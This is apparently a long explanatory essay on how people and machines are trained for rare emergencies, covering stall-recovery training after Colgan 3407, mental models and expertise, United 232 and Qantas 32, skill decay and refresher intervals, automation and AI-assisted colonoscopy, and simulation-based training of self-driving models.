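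The captain of Colgan Air 3407 had trained this way. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2010) describes how the control column began to shake, warning of a stall, while the aircraft was still more than 20 knots above its stall speed, because the crew had set the warning for icy conditions. The captain added power and stalled the aircraft by pulling the column back with 37 pounds of force. A device called a stick pusher then pushed the column forward three times to lower the nose, and he pulled against it with 41 pounds, then 90, then 160. The drill NTSB investigators described included neither surprise nor an autopilot disconnect, and the captain faced both at once.

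Roger Cox, a former airline pilot and NTSB investigator, argues in Aviation Week's *The Crosscheck* that this was negative training. He thinks the captain was trying to hold his altitude, as years of drills had taught him to do. Cox had once assumed that no pilot mistook the old drill for a real stall recovery. He changed his mind after a DC-8 cargo jet crashed on a test flight in 1996, killing all six people on board. A manager at the airline had insisted on recovering with engine power, which appeared to work in the company's simulator, and the pilots held the nose high all the way down.

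The NTSB did not go that far about Colgan. It agreed that the training had not fully prepared the crew for an unexpected stall, but it called the captain's pull "inconsistent with his training" and attributed it to startle and confusion. He had also failed several flight tests and was weak at basic instrument flying. A Boeing chief pilot told the 2010 seminar that pulling back is a crew's natural reaction, so the captain might have pulled back even without a drill that encouraged it. The safest conclusion is that the old training failed to replace a bad instinct and probably strengthened it. The DC-8 crash is a clearer case of negative training, because its pilots did roughly what the company had taught them.

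The NTSB used the term "negative training" for something else at Colgan, a NASA film the airline showed its pilots about ice causing the tail to stall. The remedy for a tail stall is to pull back on the controls, the opposite of what a stalled wing needs. Investigators found no evidence that this type of aircraft was prone to tail stalls. They thought it unlikely that the captain was deliberately attempting a tail-stall recovery, but they worried that the film would mislead other pilots.

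Manufacturers have since agreed on a common recovery procedure, in which pilots lower the nose before they adjust the power. Cox counts 20 American accidents caused by stalls in large jets and turboprops from 1996 to 2008, and none since 2009 in which an airline pilot mishandled a stall. He credits the new training "unequivocally". The change is too large to be luck, but airlines had until 2019 to introduce full-stall training, so that training can't explain all of the earlier safe years. The FAA's revised guidance of 2012 and the other changes that followed the Colgan crash may have helped sooner.

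Some instructors feared that the new training would teach pilots to wait, because practising recovery from a full stall may require flying through several warnings that they should normally obey at once. Landman, Mol and colleagues tested this with 40 airline pilots in *Does deliberately going beyond alarms in stall recovery exercises lead to negative training?* (2023). Half slowed the aircraft themselves and let the warnings build up before recovering. The other half started with the simulator paused in or near the stall and recovered as soon as it began to move. All of them then faced an unexpected stall when a gust hit while they were setting the autopilot.

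The pilots who had flown through the warnings reacted no later than the others, averaging 2.4 seconds against 2.5. Given the spread of the results, the exercise is unlikely to have added a delay of more than about a fifth of a second. These pilots felt more time pressure, and they tended to push the nose down less sharply, which could mean either better control or more hesitation. In a separate test, four pilots from the paused group mistook the shaking of an aircraft flying too fast for a stall, while none of those who had watched stalls develop made that mistake. But Landman and colleagues compared many measures without correcting for this, and several differences fell just short of statistical significance. One session of about an hour also can't show what years of flying past warnings would do. Landman and colleagues recommend using both exercises, so that pilots see how a stall develops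 and also practise responding to one immediately.

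## Teaching how the system works

Procedures and drills prepare crews for emergencies that somebody foresaw. In other emergencies, the crew has to work out what to do from what they know about the machine, the patient or the building, which is one reason pilots study hydraulics and anaesthetists study physiology. But it isn't obvious that this knowledge helps in an emergency. Kieras and Bovair (1983) point out in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* that almost everybody can use a telephone, although very few people know how the telephone system works.

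### Skills, rules and knowledge

The usual terms for this come from Jens Rasmussen, who worked at a Danish laboratory for atomic energy. He had earlier designed a reactor control room and studied how technicians find faults in electronic circuits, according to Surfing Complexity's *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026). *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge; Signals, Signs, and Symbols* (Rasmussen, 1983) distinguishes three levels of behaviour. At the skill level, a practised person acts without conscious attention, as a pilot does when holding the wings level. At the rule level, they recognise a familiar situation and apply a stored rule or a written procedure. At the knowledge level, they have no rule to apply, so they set a goal and use their understanding of the system to predict what each action would do.

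People also use the same instrument differently at each level. A pilot who keeps adjusting the nose to hold the airspeed needle still is using the reading as a signal, a continuous quantity to follow. A pilot who simply lowers the nose when the reading is low is using it as a sign, which triggers an action. A pilot who wonders why the speed is falling at full thrust is using it as a symbol, something to reason with.

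The typical errors also differ by level. In *Rasmussen*, Johnson lists misclassifying the situation and applying the wrong rule as rule-level errors. People make knowledge-level errors because their knowledge is incomplete or incorrect, or because they have too much to do.

### Routine and adaptive experts

Hatano and Inagaki's *Two Courses of Expertise* (1984) describes two kinds of expert, whereas Rasmussen's levels describe what someone is doing at a given moment, and one person can move between them within a minute. A routine expert performs a skill quickly and accurately without understanding why it works, so the skill is useful only while conditions stay the same. An adaptive expert can explain why it works, or can at least judge which variations would still work, and so can change it when conditions change. For example, someone who grows flowers by a fixed recipe in a climate-controlled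 greenhouse may do it very well without knowing what the flowers need, while a farmer who has dealt with odd weather and plant disease has had to learn what they need.

Hatano and Inagaki suggest that practice is more likely to produce adaptive experts when conditions vary naturally, when little depends on the result, and when colleagues value understanding over speed. They present this as speculation, but they tested part of it by asking students to translate a letter. Students who expected to be evaluated looked up more words but did less to convey what the letter implied.

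If Hatano and Inagaki are right, a modern airliner is a poor place to become an adaptive expert, because little varies from flight to flight and pilots can't experiment while carrying passengers. A simulator can supply the variation and remove the danger. But when the session counts towards a pilot's licence, the pilot again has a good reason to follow only the standard procedure.

### How fire commanders decide

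For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 American fire officers, who averaged 23 years' experience, about difficult incidents they had handled. The researchers identified 156 points where an officer could have acted differently. At 127 of these, the officer had recognised the situation as typical and responded in the usual way, without considering an alternative. Officers compared options at 18 points and had to invent a response at the other 11. The officers made 132 of the decisions in under a minute.

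Klein and colleagues call this recognition-primed decision making. An officer who doubts the first idea imagines carrying it out. If the imagined version goes wrong, the officer changes it or moves on to the next idea, still considering only one at a time.

The officers were reconstructing their decisions from memory, and the interviewers sometimes had to suggest the alternatives themselves. Klein and colleagues didn't test whether the officers decided correctly, so their results can't show that recognition works better than analysis. Recognition also depends on having met something similar before. A fire at an oil pumping station took almost a week to contain and was outside the local firefighters' experience. Officers relied on recognition at only 10 of 22 decision points in that fire and eventually called in consultants.

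### Three descriptions of one fire

In another of the incidents, an officer led his crew into a burning house, found what looked like the source of the fire at the back, and sprayed water on it. The water had less effect than it should have. He backed off and tried again. Then he noticed that the house was getting very hot and was very quiet. He had no idea what was going on, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement.

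In Rasmussen's terms, the officer handled the hose at the skill level and attacked the source of the fire at the rule level. When the rule failed, he could have moved to the knowledge level and reasoned that a fire that heats a room quietly and that water doesn't reach is probably behind or below something solid. He didn't, and seems to have fallen back on another rule, which is to leave when a fire makes no sense.

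By Hatano and Inagaki's test, the officer was more than a routine expert, who might have kept spraying. But he couldn't explain what was wrong, which a fully adaptive expert could have done. Klein and colleagues are interested in how he chose. He reacted because the heat, the noise and the effect of the water didn't fit together as they had in fires he knew. He didn't weigh staying against leaving.

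These descriptions are compatible, but they suggest different training. Rasmussen's would support teaching how fire and heat move through a building. Hatano and Inagaki's would support varied practice fires in which instructors ask trainees why each step works. For Klein and colleagues, the officer mainly needed to have seen more fires, including some in basements.

### Learning a device with and without a model

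Kieras and Bovair tested whether understanding helps by teaching 40 people to operate a small control panel. The goal was to make a light flash using a power switch, a selector knob and two buttons. Everyone learned the same ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions, and practised each until they got it right three times in a row.

Half of the participants first learned a model of the device. Kieras and Bovair told them that the device fired a weapon on the starship from *Star Trek*, and showed them a diagram of power flowing through a booster into two energy stores, either of which could feed the weapon. The other half learned the procedures by rote.

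| | Learned the model first | Learned by rote |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a procedure | 194 seconds | 270 seconds |
| Correct responses after a week | 78% | 71% |
| Used a short cut after a week, where one existed | 48% | 16% |
| Average time to carry out a procedure as taught, after a week | 16.2 seconds | 19.2 seconds |

Kieras and Bovair deliberately made some procedures inefficient. One told people to press a firing button even though an unlit lamp already showed that nothing could work. People who knew what the lamp meant could take a shortcut by skipping the useless steps.

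A second experiment comes closer to a rare emergency, because its ten participants had to work out the procedures themselves. Only five had learned the model. On the first malfunction, they tried an average of 9.8 actions, compared with 46.6 for the other five. By the last round, trial and error had brought both groups to about eight, so the model helped mainly the first time. In a real emergency there may be no second time, and some of the actions people try could be fatal.

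Kieras and Bovair argue that a model of how a device works helps only if people can use it to infer what to do, and that even a quite superficial model can be enough. In a follow-up, *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, Kieras concluded that people benefit from knowing how the parts and controls connect, but that knowing the device's overall purpose or the general principles behind it was not important. For a pilot, this would mean learning which pump supplies which control and spending less time on the physics of fluids.

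### Teaching medical students mechanisms

*The Value of Basic Science in Clinical Diagnosis* (Woods, Neville and colleagues, 2006) reports a similar experiment with 58 medical students, who spent 15 to 20 minutes studying four diseases. All of them read the same symptoms. One group also read how each disease produces its symptoms, while the other read facts that don't help with diagnosis, such as how common the disease is. The students then diagnosed 12 written cases, and another 12 a week later.

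At first, the mechanism group got 71% correct and the other group 70%. A week later, the mechanism group had dropped to 62% and the other to 51%, even though both still remembered the symptoms about equally well. Woods and colleagues suggest that knowing the mechanism helped students see which symptoms fit together, so the students gave those symptoms more weight.

Several experiments have found this advantage. In an earlier one by Woods, Brooks and Norman, 36 undergraduates again showed no difference at first, but a week later those taught mechanisms got 52% right and those taught the probabilities of symptoms got 43%. In a further test of retention, Woods, Brooks and Norman (2007) found scores of 89% for the mechanism group and 78% for the comparison group. Woods, Brooks and Norman also found, using invented diseases, that beginners who knew the mechanisms did better on cases that included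 irrelevant findings or unfamiliar terms. This matters because emergencies seldom match textbook descriptions.

All these results come from one group of researchers, and the participants were beginners who knew the diseases only from a short lesson. Experienced doctors rely a lot on remembered cases, so they may gain less. A week is also short compared with the years that can pass before a rare emergency.

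### United 232

On 19 July 1989, a United Airlines DC-10 was cruising at 37,000 feet over Iowa when a disc in its tail engine broke apart. The fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems. The pilots could no longer move the flight controls, and they had no procedure for losing all three systems because the designers had considered it practically impossible.

The aircraft began to roll to the right. The crew cut thrust on the left engine and increased it on the right, which swung the nose left and brought the wings level. Captain Al Haynes later said he had no idea how they thought of it, so they may not have reasoned it out deliberately.

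Controlling the height was harder. An aircraft with no working controls tends to swoop. When its nose drops, it gains speed, and the extra speed produces extra lift, which raises the nose until the aircraft slows and drops again. Each swoop took about a minute. Adding thrust to engines under the wings pushes the nose up, so the pilots had to go against most pilots' instincts by adding power as the aircraft dived and gained speed, and reducing it as the aircraft climbed and slowed.

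Dennis Fitch, an off-duty United instructor travelling as a passenger, came to the cockpit and worked the throttles while the others flew the approach and talked to people on the ground. They reached Sioux City airport 44 minutes after the failure. They couldn't extend the flaps, so the aircraft came in at about 215 knots, far faster than normal, and was descending quickly. The right wing dropped just before touchdown, and the aircraft broke up and burned. Of the 296 people on board, 184 survived.

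### Qantas 32

On 4 November 2010, an engine burst on a Qantas Airbus A380 about four minutes after it left Singapore with 469 people on board. Fragments cut through wiring, fuel tanks and hydraulic lines in the left wing, and dozens of alerts appeared on the cockpit screens. Captain Richard de Crespigny held the aircraft level, and the crew stayed near the airport while they worked through the checklists, which took about 50 minutes.

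The crew didn't do everything the checklists called for. The fuel was out of balance, and the standard remedy was to move fuel between tanks. They decided against it because fuel was leaking from the damaged wing and they couldn't trust the transfer system.

De Crespigny found it hard to keep track of so many failures. By his account, he instead asked what still worked, and whether that was enough to fly the A380 like a simple light aircraft. Nuclear procedures based on safety functions follow much the same logic. The crew still had usable thrust, enough flight control and some braking, and they could lower the wheels by gravity. They tested how the aircraft handled before committing to the approach. They calculated that they would stop with only about 100 metres of the 4,000-metre runway to spare. They landed, and nobody was hurt.

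### What else helped the crews

Instructors often use both flights to argue for teaching pilots how their aircraft work. But both crews had other advantages:

| | United 232 | Qantas 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the failure to the ground | 44 minutes | About an hour and three-quarters |
| Pilots in the cockpit | Four, including an instructor | Five, including three captains |
| What they still had | Thrust from two engines | Three running engines and partial flight controls |
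| Good fortune | Daylight, fair weather and National Guard rescuers already at the airport | Debris that spared the cabin and enough of the controls |

The crews of Air France 447 and US Airways 1549 had only a few minutes. Extra pilots also let one person think while another flew, which a normal crew of two can't do for long.

Experience helped too, though it's hard to say how much. Haynes counted 103 years of flying experience in his cockpit, but no practice at what they had to do. By later accounts, though, Fitch had tried flying with only the throttles in a simulator after reading about Japan Airlines 123, a Boeing 747 that lost its hydraulics in 1985. So at least part of what looks like reasoning on the spot may have been learned from an earlier accident.

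Japan Airlines 123 also shows the importance of luck. Its pilots used thrust to keep it in the air for about half an hour, but it hit a mountain, and 520 of the 524 people on board died. It had lost most of its tail fin, which made it harder to control than United 232's DC-10. The NTSB had pilots attempt that flight's landing in a simulator and concluded that it depended too much on chance for crews to train for it.

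The crew's understanding of the aircraft probably explains how United 232 reached an airport at all, but it explains less about who survived the landing. On Qantas 32, it explains the decision not to transfer fuel, but the aircraft was still controllable, and a crew that followed every checklist might also have landed it. The two flights are also a biased sample, because instructors prefer to tell stories in which clever reasoning worked.

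### The case against theory

Reasoning takes time and working memory, and people are short of both in an emergency. Klein and colleagues cite experiments by Zakay and Wooler and by Rouse in which training in analytical decision methods helped people make better decisions when they had enough time, but not when time was restricted. John Mark Norris, a fire officer, goes further in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fireground*, saying it makes no sense to train officers to weigh several options when doing so will make them fail in the critical seconds.

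Quick reasoning can also leave out something important. One of Klein's officers had to rescue a semi-conscious woman hanging face down from the supports of a road sign. He imagined using two standard kinds of harness and rejected both because they attach from the front. In under a minute, he thought of the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fastens at the back. The idea was clever, but those belts are sized for people in thick coats. The woman slipped through it and fell, and a crew on a ladder below happened to be in position to catch her. The officer realised only afterwards that he could have used a rope.

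Wrong theories are a more serious problem, because they can make a harmful action seem sensible. The fear of overfilling the pressurizer had this effect at Three Mile Island. Even a correct model can mislead people. In Kieras and Bovair's first experiment, the model group made fewer errors overall than the rote group, but it more often failed to press the firing button when the device could still work. The model group made this mistake roughly 49 times (28% of its errors) and the rote group roughly 15 times (5%). People in the model group seem to have been too ready to conclude that the device could no longer work.

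Theory also takes time away from practice. Learning the model took 1,141 seconds on average and saved about 760 seconds across the ten procedures. At that rate, trainees would have needed about 15 procedures to recover the time they spent learning the model. A real aircraft has far more procedures, but a model of it also takes far longer to learn.

### Deciding what to teach

The critics are right about emergencies that are known in advance and leave only seconds to act. A pilot in a stall needs to lower the nose, and knowing the theory of lift won't help unless the movement is already automatic. Vicente and Rasmussen's *Ecological Interface Design* applies a similar idea to control panels, arguing that displays should support all three levels of behaviour without forcing people to a higher level than the task requires.

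The defenders of theory are right that it helps when a failure has no written procedure, provided that the crew can keep control long enough to think. Both flights met that condition, Qantas 32 by a much wider margin. Theory also helps a crew that has a procedure judge whether one of its steps would do harm. Drills complement theory because the drilled actions can give the crew time to reason.

Understanding how a system works may also help people make fast decisions. Woods, Howey and colleagues (2006) asked students to diagnose cases as quickly as possible or slowly and carefully. Students who had learned the causes did better than the others when hurried (71% against 66%) but worse when they took their time (67% against 73%). If the benefit came from working through the mechanism step by step, it should have been larger with more time. Learning the causes had probably made each disease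 easier to recognise, just as years of practice help fire commanders recognise situations.

All this favours short lessons that explain how particular parts connect and tie each fact to something the trainee will see or do. Woods, Neville and colleagues expect little benefit from a physiology course that never links mechanisms to symptoms, and the same probably applies to a hydraulics lecture that leaves out cockpit alerts. An instructor could follow the lecture with a simulated leak that no checklist covers, and ask the crew to predict what each switch will do before they touch it. Wrong predictions would reveal misunderstandings of the system before they could cause harm.

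## Keeping rarely used skills

People lose skills they don't use, whereas a neural network's parameters stay the same until someone trains it again. A pilot who handled an engine fire well in the simulator in March may handle one badly in December. Researchers measure the loss by training people to a set standard, leaving them without practice for days or months, and then testing them again.

### How fast skills fade

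Experiments can measure skill loss in different units, such as errors or seconds, so researchers who combine their results express each loss in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the trainees' scores were spread. Someone who was average at the end of training and then lost one standard deviation would do worse than about 84% of newly trained people.

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 53 articles on all kinds of trained skill. Tatel and Ackerman's *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) draws on 457 reports and covers only skills that involve physical movement, such as inserting a breathing tube. The average loss grew by 0.08 standard deviations a month for accuracy and by 0.06 for speed. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, the dissertation behind that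 paper, works out the losses over two years:

| Time without practice | Loss, 1998 analysis | Loss of accuracy, newer analysis | Gain in accuracy remaining | Loss of speed, newer analysis | Gain in speed remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.65 | 0.48 | 68% | 0.33 | 83% |
| 6 months | 1.39 | 0.72 | 52% | 0.52 | 72% |
| 12 months | 1.03 | 1.18 | 20% | 0.90 | 52% |
| 24 months | 1.27 | 2.12 | None | 1.66 | 12% |

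(Losses are in standard deviations. The 1998 figures are averages for one to three months, three to six months, six to twelve months, and more than a year.)

Neither analysis gives a reliable timetable. The 1998 losses go up and down because each row pools different tasks, and the last row comes from only three results. The newer analysis fits a straight line, which implies that people lose all their gains in accuracy soon after 15 months. That seems too pessimistic, and only 14 of the 493 intervals Tatel collected were longer than a year. Time without practice explained only about 14% of the variation in accuracy results. People also kept real-world skills better than laboratory ones, so the averages probably overstate the loss for a working pilot or doctor.

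People lose accuracy faster than speed. On average, they lose half their gain in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half their gain in speed after 13 months. Arthur and colleagues found the same pattern, with losses of 1.00 for accuracy and 0.32 for speed. So someone who is out of practice may still work quickly while making more mistakes, which makes the loss hard for a colleague to notice.

### Which parts of a skill go first

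People tend to lose more of their skill at mental tasks than at physical ones. In a 1998 meta-analysis, Arthur and colleagues found an average loss of 1.15 standard deviations for mental tasks and 0.75 for physical ones. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, another meta-analysis, also links greater mental demands to greater loss. It found that people lose skill faster at fixed sequences of separate steps, such as a preflight check, than at continuous tasks, such as steering. Arthur and colleagues found the opposite, but 85 of their 120 results for continuous tasks came from mainly mental tasks, which they suspected had distorted the comparison.

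Ablordeppey, Terian and colleagues (2025), in *Low Frequency, High Complexity*, scored the parts of a single skill separately. They taught seven emergency doctors to pass an ultrasound probe down a patient's gullet during a cardiac arrest and look at the heart (resuscitative transoesophageal echocardiography). The doctors practised on a simulator monthly for four months, until each could obtain eight standard views without an error. For each view, they earned one point for naming it, two for describing how to set the probe, and one for getting the image. All seven finished with the full 32 points.

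The pandemic then stopped all practice for six months. In an unannounced test afterwards, the doctors averaged 19 points. On the three views that guidelines recommend for cardiac arrest, they had forgotten names and probe settings but could still get the images. A doctor can use an image without remembering what it's called, so the drop in the total score probably overstates the practical loss. But nobody tested whether the doctors could still interpret a diseased heart. A month later their scores had risen to about 26 without any feedback, so taking the test seems to have worked as practice. The exact numbers could easily be wrong, because there were only seven doctors and the same instructor trained and scored them.

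Skill also fades faster for some procedures than for others. Stritzke, Murthy and colleagues (2023), in *Advanced neonatal procedural skills*, trained 23 junior doctors in six rare newborn procedures and retested 16 of them after 9 to 12 months. On a five-point scale, their average score for exchange transfusion, in which the doctor gradually replaces a baby's blood, fell from 4.7 to 3.9. Their average for draining fluid from the abdomen barely changed, from 4.9 to 4.8. Exchange transfusion involves calculating volumes and setting up lines correctly, with relatively little handwork after that, which fits the general pattern.

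This is another reason to give crews checklists. People forget names, settings and the order of steps soonest, and a checklist provides these. The crew then has to remember only the movements, which people forget more slowly.

### Infant emergencies years after a course

An emergency doctor who mainly treats adults may go years without having to help a baby breathe. Ansquer, Mesnier and colleagues (2019), in *Long-term retention assessment after simulation-based-training of pediatric procedural skills*, tested 107 emergency doctors in France and French Guiana on a mannequin of an unconscious three-month-old. Of these doctors, 88 had passed the same university course on such emergencies and 19 had never taken it.

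| Time since the course | Doctors | Median score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 6 months | 23 | 85 |
| 6 months to 2 years | 20 | 70 |
| 2 to 4 years | 22 | 70 |
| 4 years or more | 23 | 35 |
| Never took it | 19 | 35 |

After four years, the doctors did no better than those who had never taken the course. They had a median of 15 years' clinical experience, but across all the groups experience made no detectable difference to the score. Almost everyone remembered to ventilate the baby with a bag and mask, as they would an adult, but only 29% inserted a tube into the stomach, the step that differs most from adult care.

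The doctors' confidence didn't fall with their scores. Those trained at least four years earlier rated their confidence at 6 out of 10, and the most recently trained rated theirs at 5, a difference that could be due to chance. In the newborn study, too, trainees felt slightly more competent at defibrillation after a year, although their observed performance had dropped.

Ansquer and colleagues tested each doctor only once, so they compared different people, and the older groups may have learned less to begin with. Still, a fall from 85 to 35 is too large to explain away easily, and it happened in doctors who had volunteered to be tested.

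Long-term evidence like this is rare. *Procedural Skills Decay in Emergency Medicine* (Oskar, Prehoda and colleagues, 2026) reviews 37 studies of emergency doctors. Six were randomised trials, and only two followed skills beyond a year. Most of the studies evaluated a new training course and checked retention only as a secondary question. Many tested only trainees, and the review describes the data on fully qualified senior doctors as sparse. In one of the few exceptions, Werner and colleagues found that 28 senior paediatric emergency doctors were still good at placing a line in a large vein a year after training.

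Even the label "retained" can be misleading. The review includes a 2021 conference abstract by Ablordeppey, apparently about the same seven doctors, which concluded that their ultrasound skills were durable after six months. The full paper reports a 41% loss over the same period. Both conclusions are defensible because the doctors could still get the most important images but had lost much of the rest of the skill. Still, anyone counting studies for and against skill decay would count one on each side.

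### What slows the loss

Trainees can keep practising after they first get a task right, which psychologists call overlearning. Earlier reviewers considered this the most important protection against forgetting. Arthur and colleagues found only a weak effect, but just 30 of their results had any information on overlearning, and the amounts of extra practice in those were similar. Practising under the conditions of the real task also seems to help, but only four of their results on this came from people tested in changed conditions.

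For rare emergencies, the more practical question is how to divide the practice time. Resuscitation courses are traditionally long and infrequent, and their certificates commonly last two years. A nurse whose skill lapses after six months could therefore spend the next 18 months with a valid certificate and poor technique. Sullivan, Elshenawy and colleagues (2019), in *Acquiring and Maintaining Technical Skills Using Simulation*, call such courses refresher training, because they rebuild a skill that the person may already have lost. They prefer maintenance training, which uses short sessions frequent enough to stop the skill from lapsing.

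In *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills* (2019), Anderson and colleagues randomly assigned people to practise cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) every month, every three months, every six months or once a year. A year later, 58% of the monthly group performed excellent CPR, compared with 26% of the three-month group, 21% of the six-month group and 15% of the yearly group. But only 26 people completed the monthly schedule, compared with 46 to 48 in each of the other groups, so those who completed it may have been unusually motivated.

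Smaller trials also support refreshing a skill before it is lost. Oskar and colleagues describe a trial of 38 hospital staff in which those who took a short refresher at six months kept their CPR technique at twelve months, while the others lost some of theirs. However, a study of 113 emergency doctors in the review found no difference in CPR between those trained recently and those whose last course was more than two years earlier. Emergency doctors see cardiac arrests regularly, so for them CPR may not be a rarely used skill.

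Very few studies connect short practice sessions to patients' survival. In one from Tanzania, staff who had already taken a course in newborn resuscitation began practising on a simulator for three to five minutes a week. Sullivan and colleagues reported that fewer babies died in their first 24 hours of life after the weekly practice began. The study compared the periods before and after, so other improvements in care may have contributed.

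### The ironies of automation

Automation makes the problem worse because it takes away routine practice. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, explained that engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person. That person then has to watch the machine and take over if it fails.

Taking over requires manual skill, which the person no longer practises because the machine does the work. It also requires understanding what the process is currently doing, which people learn by controlling it and may not learn by watching. The person usually has to take over when something has gone wrong, so the task is harder than the routine work they used to do. The crew of Air France 447, for example, had to take over at an altitude where they had little experience of flying by hand.

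Bainbridge also argued that the first generation of operators can hide the problem. They learned the job by doing it manually and still have those skills when it is automated, but their successors won't. So an automated plant can run safely for years and then become more dangerous as experienced staff retire, even if the equipment stays the same. The more reliable the machine, the less practice people get at taking over, and the more the employer may have to spend on training them.

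She proposed letting operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift, or giving them regular simulator practice. She recognised that nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of, so operators also need general strategies.

Airline pilots are a good test of this argument, because autopilots do most of their flying. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' hand flying and instrument scanning were mostly sound, though many said they rarely practised them. They had more trouble with the mental work that automation normally does, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument.

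This supports Bainbridge's claim that pilots lose understanding more than her claim that they lose manual control, and it matches the wider evidence that mental skills fade first. The pilots who did worse on the mental tasks also tended to think about unrelated things more often while the automation was on. If inattention is the cause, an airline that only tells pilots to hand-fly more approaches could be having them practise the skills that have declined least. Pilots might gain more from predicting what the automation will do next, or from navigating a leg without the map.

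Casner and colleagues had no record of how well these pilots flew earlier in their careers, so they couldn't directly measure any loss of skill. The pilots may also belong to Bainbridge's first generation, with years of manual flying experience. The results are weaker evidence about pilots who have flown highly automated aircraft from the start.

### Colonoscopy with and without AI

Doctors who use AI may face the same problem. During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), published in a Lancet journal, examined whether doctors who get used to this help become worse at searching without it.

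Researchers studied 19 experienced doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The doctors then used it for only some examinations. In the three months before the introduction, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, they found one in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without AI (22.4%). Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

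The study's design doesn't rule out other explanations. It did not randomly assign patients to the earlier or later period, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The doctors were also busier, and hurried doctors miss more. They performed 795 colonoscopies in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, including those assisted by AI. The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, lower than the same doctors had achieved without AI a few months earlier. Since AI has generally raised detection rates in randomised trials, this suggests something besides the doctors' skill had changed.

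Three months is also a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill, especially as they were still doing unaided examinations. If AI did cause the drop, a change of habit seems more likely than forgetting. A doctor who expects the software to mark growths may search less actively, even when it is off. Practice on old images might not fix that, but regular unaided examinations with feedback on missed growths might. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then tested everyone unaided, would show much more clearly whether AI caused the drop.

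### Choosing a refresher interval

Suppose an emergency department is deciding how often its 20 doctors should practise infant resuscitation. A session costs £250 per doctor, or £5,000 for everyone. The department treats one infant a year who needs resuscitation, and a newly trained doctor lowers the risk of death by two percentage points compared with an untrained one. If the hospital values preventing a death at £2 million, losing all the benefit of training would cost it 0.02 × £2 million, or £40,000 a year.

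These figures are illustrative, but we can estimate the rate of loss from the French doctors by assuming that the benefit of a session falls in a straight line to zero over four years. With a session every T years, the doctors will on average have lost T/8 of the benefit. The total yearly cost is then £5,000/T for training plus £40,000 × T/8 for the expected loss.

| Interval between sessions | Training cost per year | Expected loss per year | Total |
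|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | £20,000 | £1,250 | £21,250 |
| 6 months | £10,000 | £2,500 | £12,500 |
| 1 year | £5,000 | £5,000 | £10,000 |
| 2 years | £2,500 | £10,000 | £12,500 |
| 4 years | £1,250 | £20,000 | £21,250 |

A yearly session is cheapest overall. Halving or doubling the interval adds only 25% to the total cost, so the hospital doesn't need very precise figures. If training prevented four times as many deaths, the best interval would only fall to six months. If the doctors lost their skill at Tatel and Ackerman's average rate for accuracy, with half gone after 6.5 months and all of it soon after 15, the best interval would be about seven months.

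Making the sessions cheaper would save more than finding the best interval between them. If ten minutes with a mannequin on the ward cost £15 per doctor, the best interval would be about three months and the yearly total would fall to roughly £2,450. This assumes that ten minutes fully restores the skill, which is plausible for a doctor who last practised three months ago but not for one who last practised four years ago.

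The department could save more time by starting each session with a test and letting anyone who passes go back to work, as Sullivan and colleagues suggest. It shouldn't let doctors judge for themselves whether they need the practice, because the French doctors who had lost all the benefit of their course felt about as confident as those who had just finished it.

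## Training AI systems in simulated emergencies

A drill for a self-driving car has much the same stages as one for a maternity team, but software performs most of the instructor's tasks. The drill trains the driving model, the neural network that chooses the car's movements.

### One drill, step by step

Suppose engineers want a robotaxi to cope with a car that suddenly cuts across three lanes of a freeway.

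1. They take a recorded drive in which this nearly happened, or invent one.
2. Software makes many versions of it, changing the other car's speed, the gap it leaves, the weather and the surrounding traffic.
3. The driving model acts in each version. The simulator works out what the car's sensors would pick up next and how other drivers would respond.
4. A scoring program grades the run.
5. The training program uses the score to update the model by reinforcement learning.
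6. The model tries again on new versions, and engineers later test it on scenarios it hasn't practised.

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, trains its cars this way. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls the parts the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic, which does the scoring. The Critic also identifies poor driving in real trips. Waymo then generates better responses to those situations, trains the Driver on them and tests it in simulation before updating the cars.

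The third step is harder than it looks because a simulator that only replays a recording is no use once the car does something new. The recorded traffic carries on as before, so if the robotaxi brakes earlier than it did in the recording, the truck behind may drive straight through it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) therefore calls for closed-loop simulation, in which the other road users react.

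The score also needs careful design, because training reinforces whatever raises it, including behaviour the designers didn't intend. A common design multiplies a safety number by an average of other measures, such as progress and comfort, so a crash pulls the whole score towards zero however fast and smooth the ride was. If the designers added the numbers instead, good progress could make up for a crash.

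Waymo derives its Driver, Simulator and Critic from one large model. This saves work, but all three could share the same error. If the underlying model misrepresents what deep water looks like, the Simulator may render it incorrectly, the Driver may learn to cross it, and the Critic may rate the crossing as acceptable.

### The curse of rarity

In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) explain why it would work badly to have a driving model cover billions of ordinary simulated miles and wait for emergencies to turn up.

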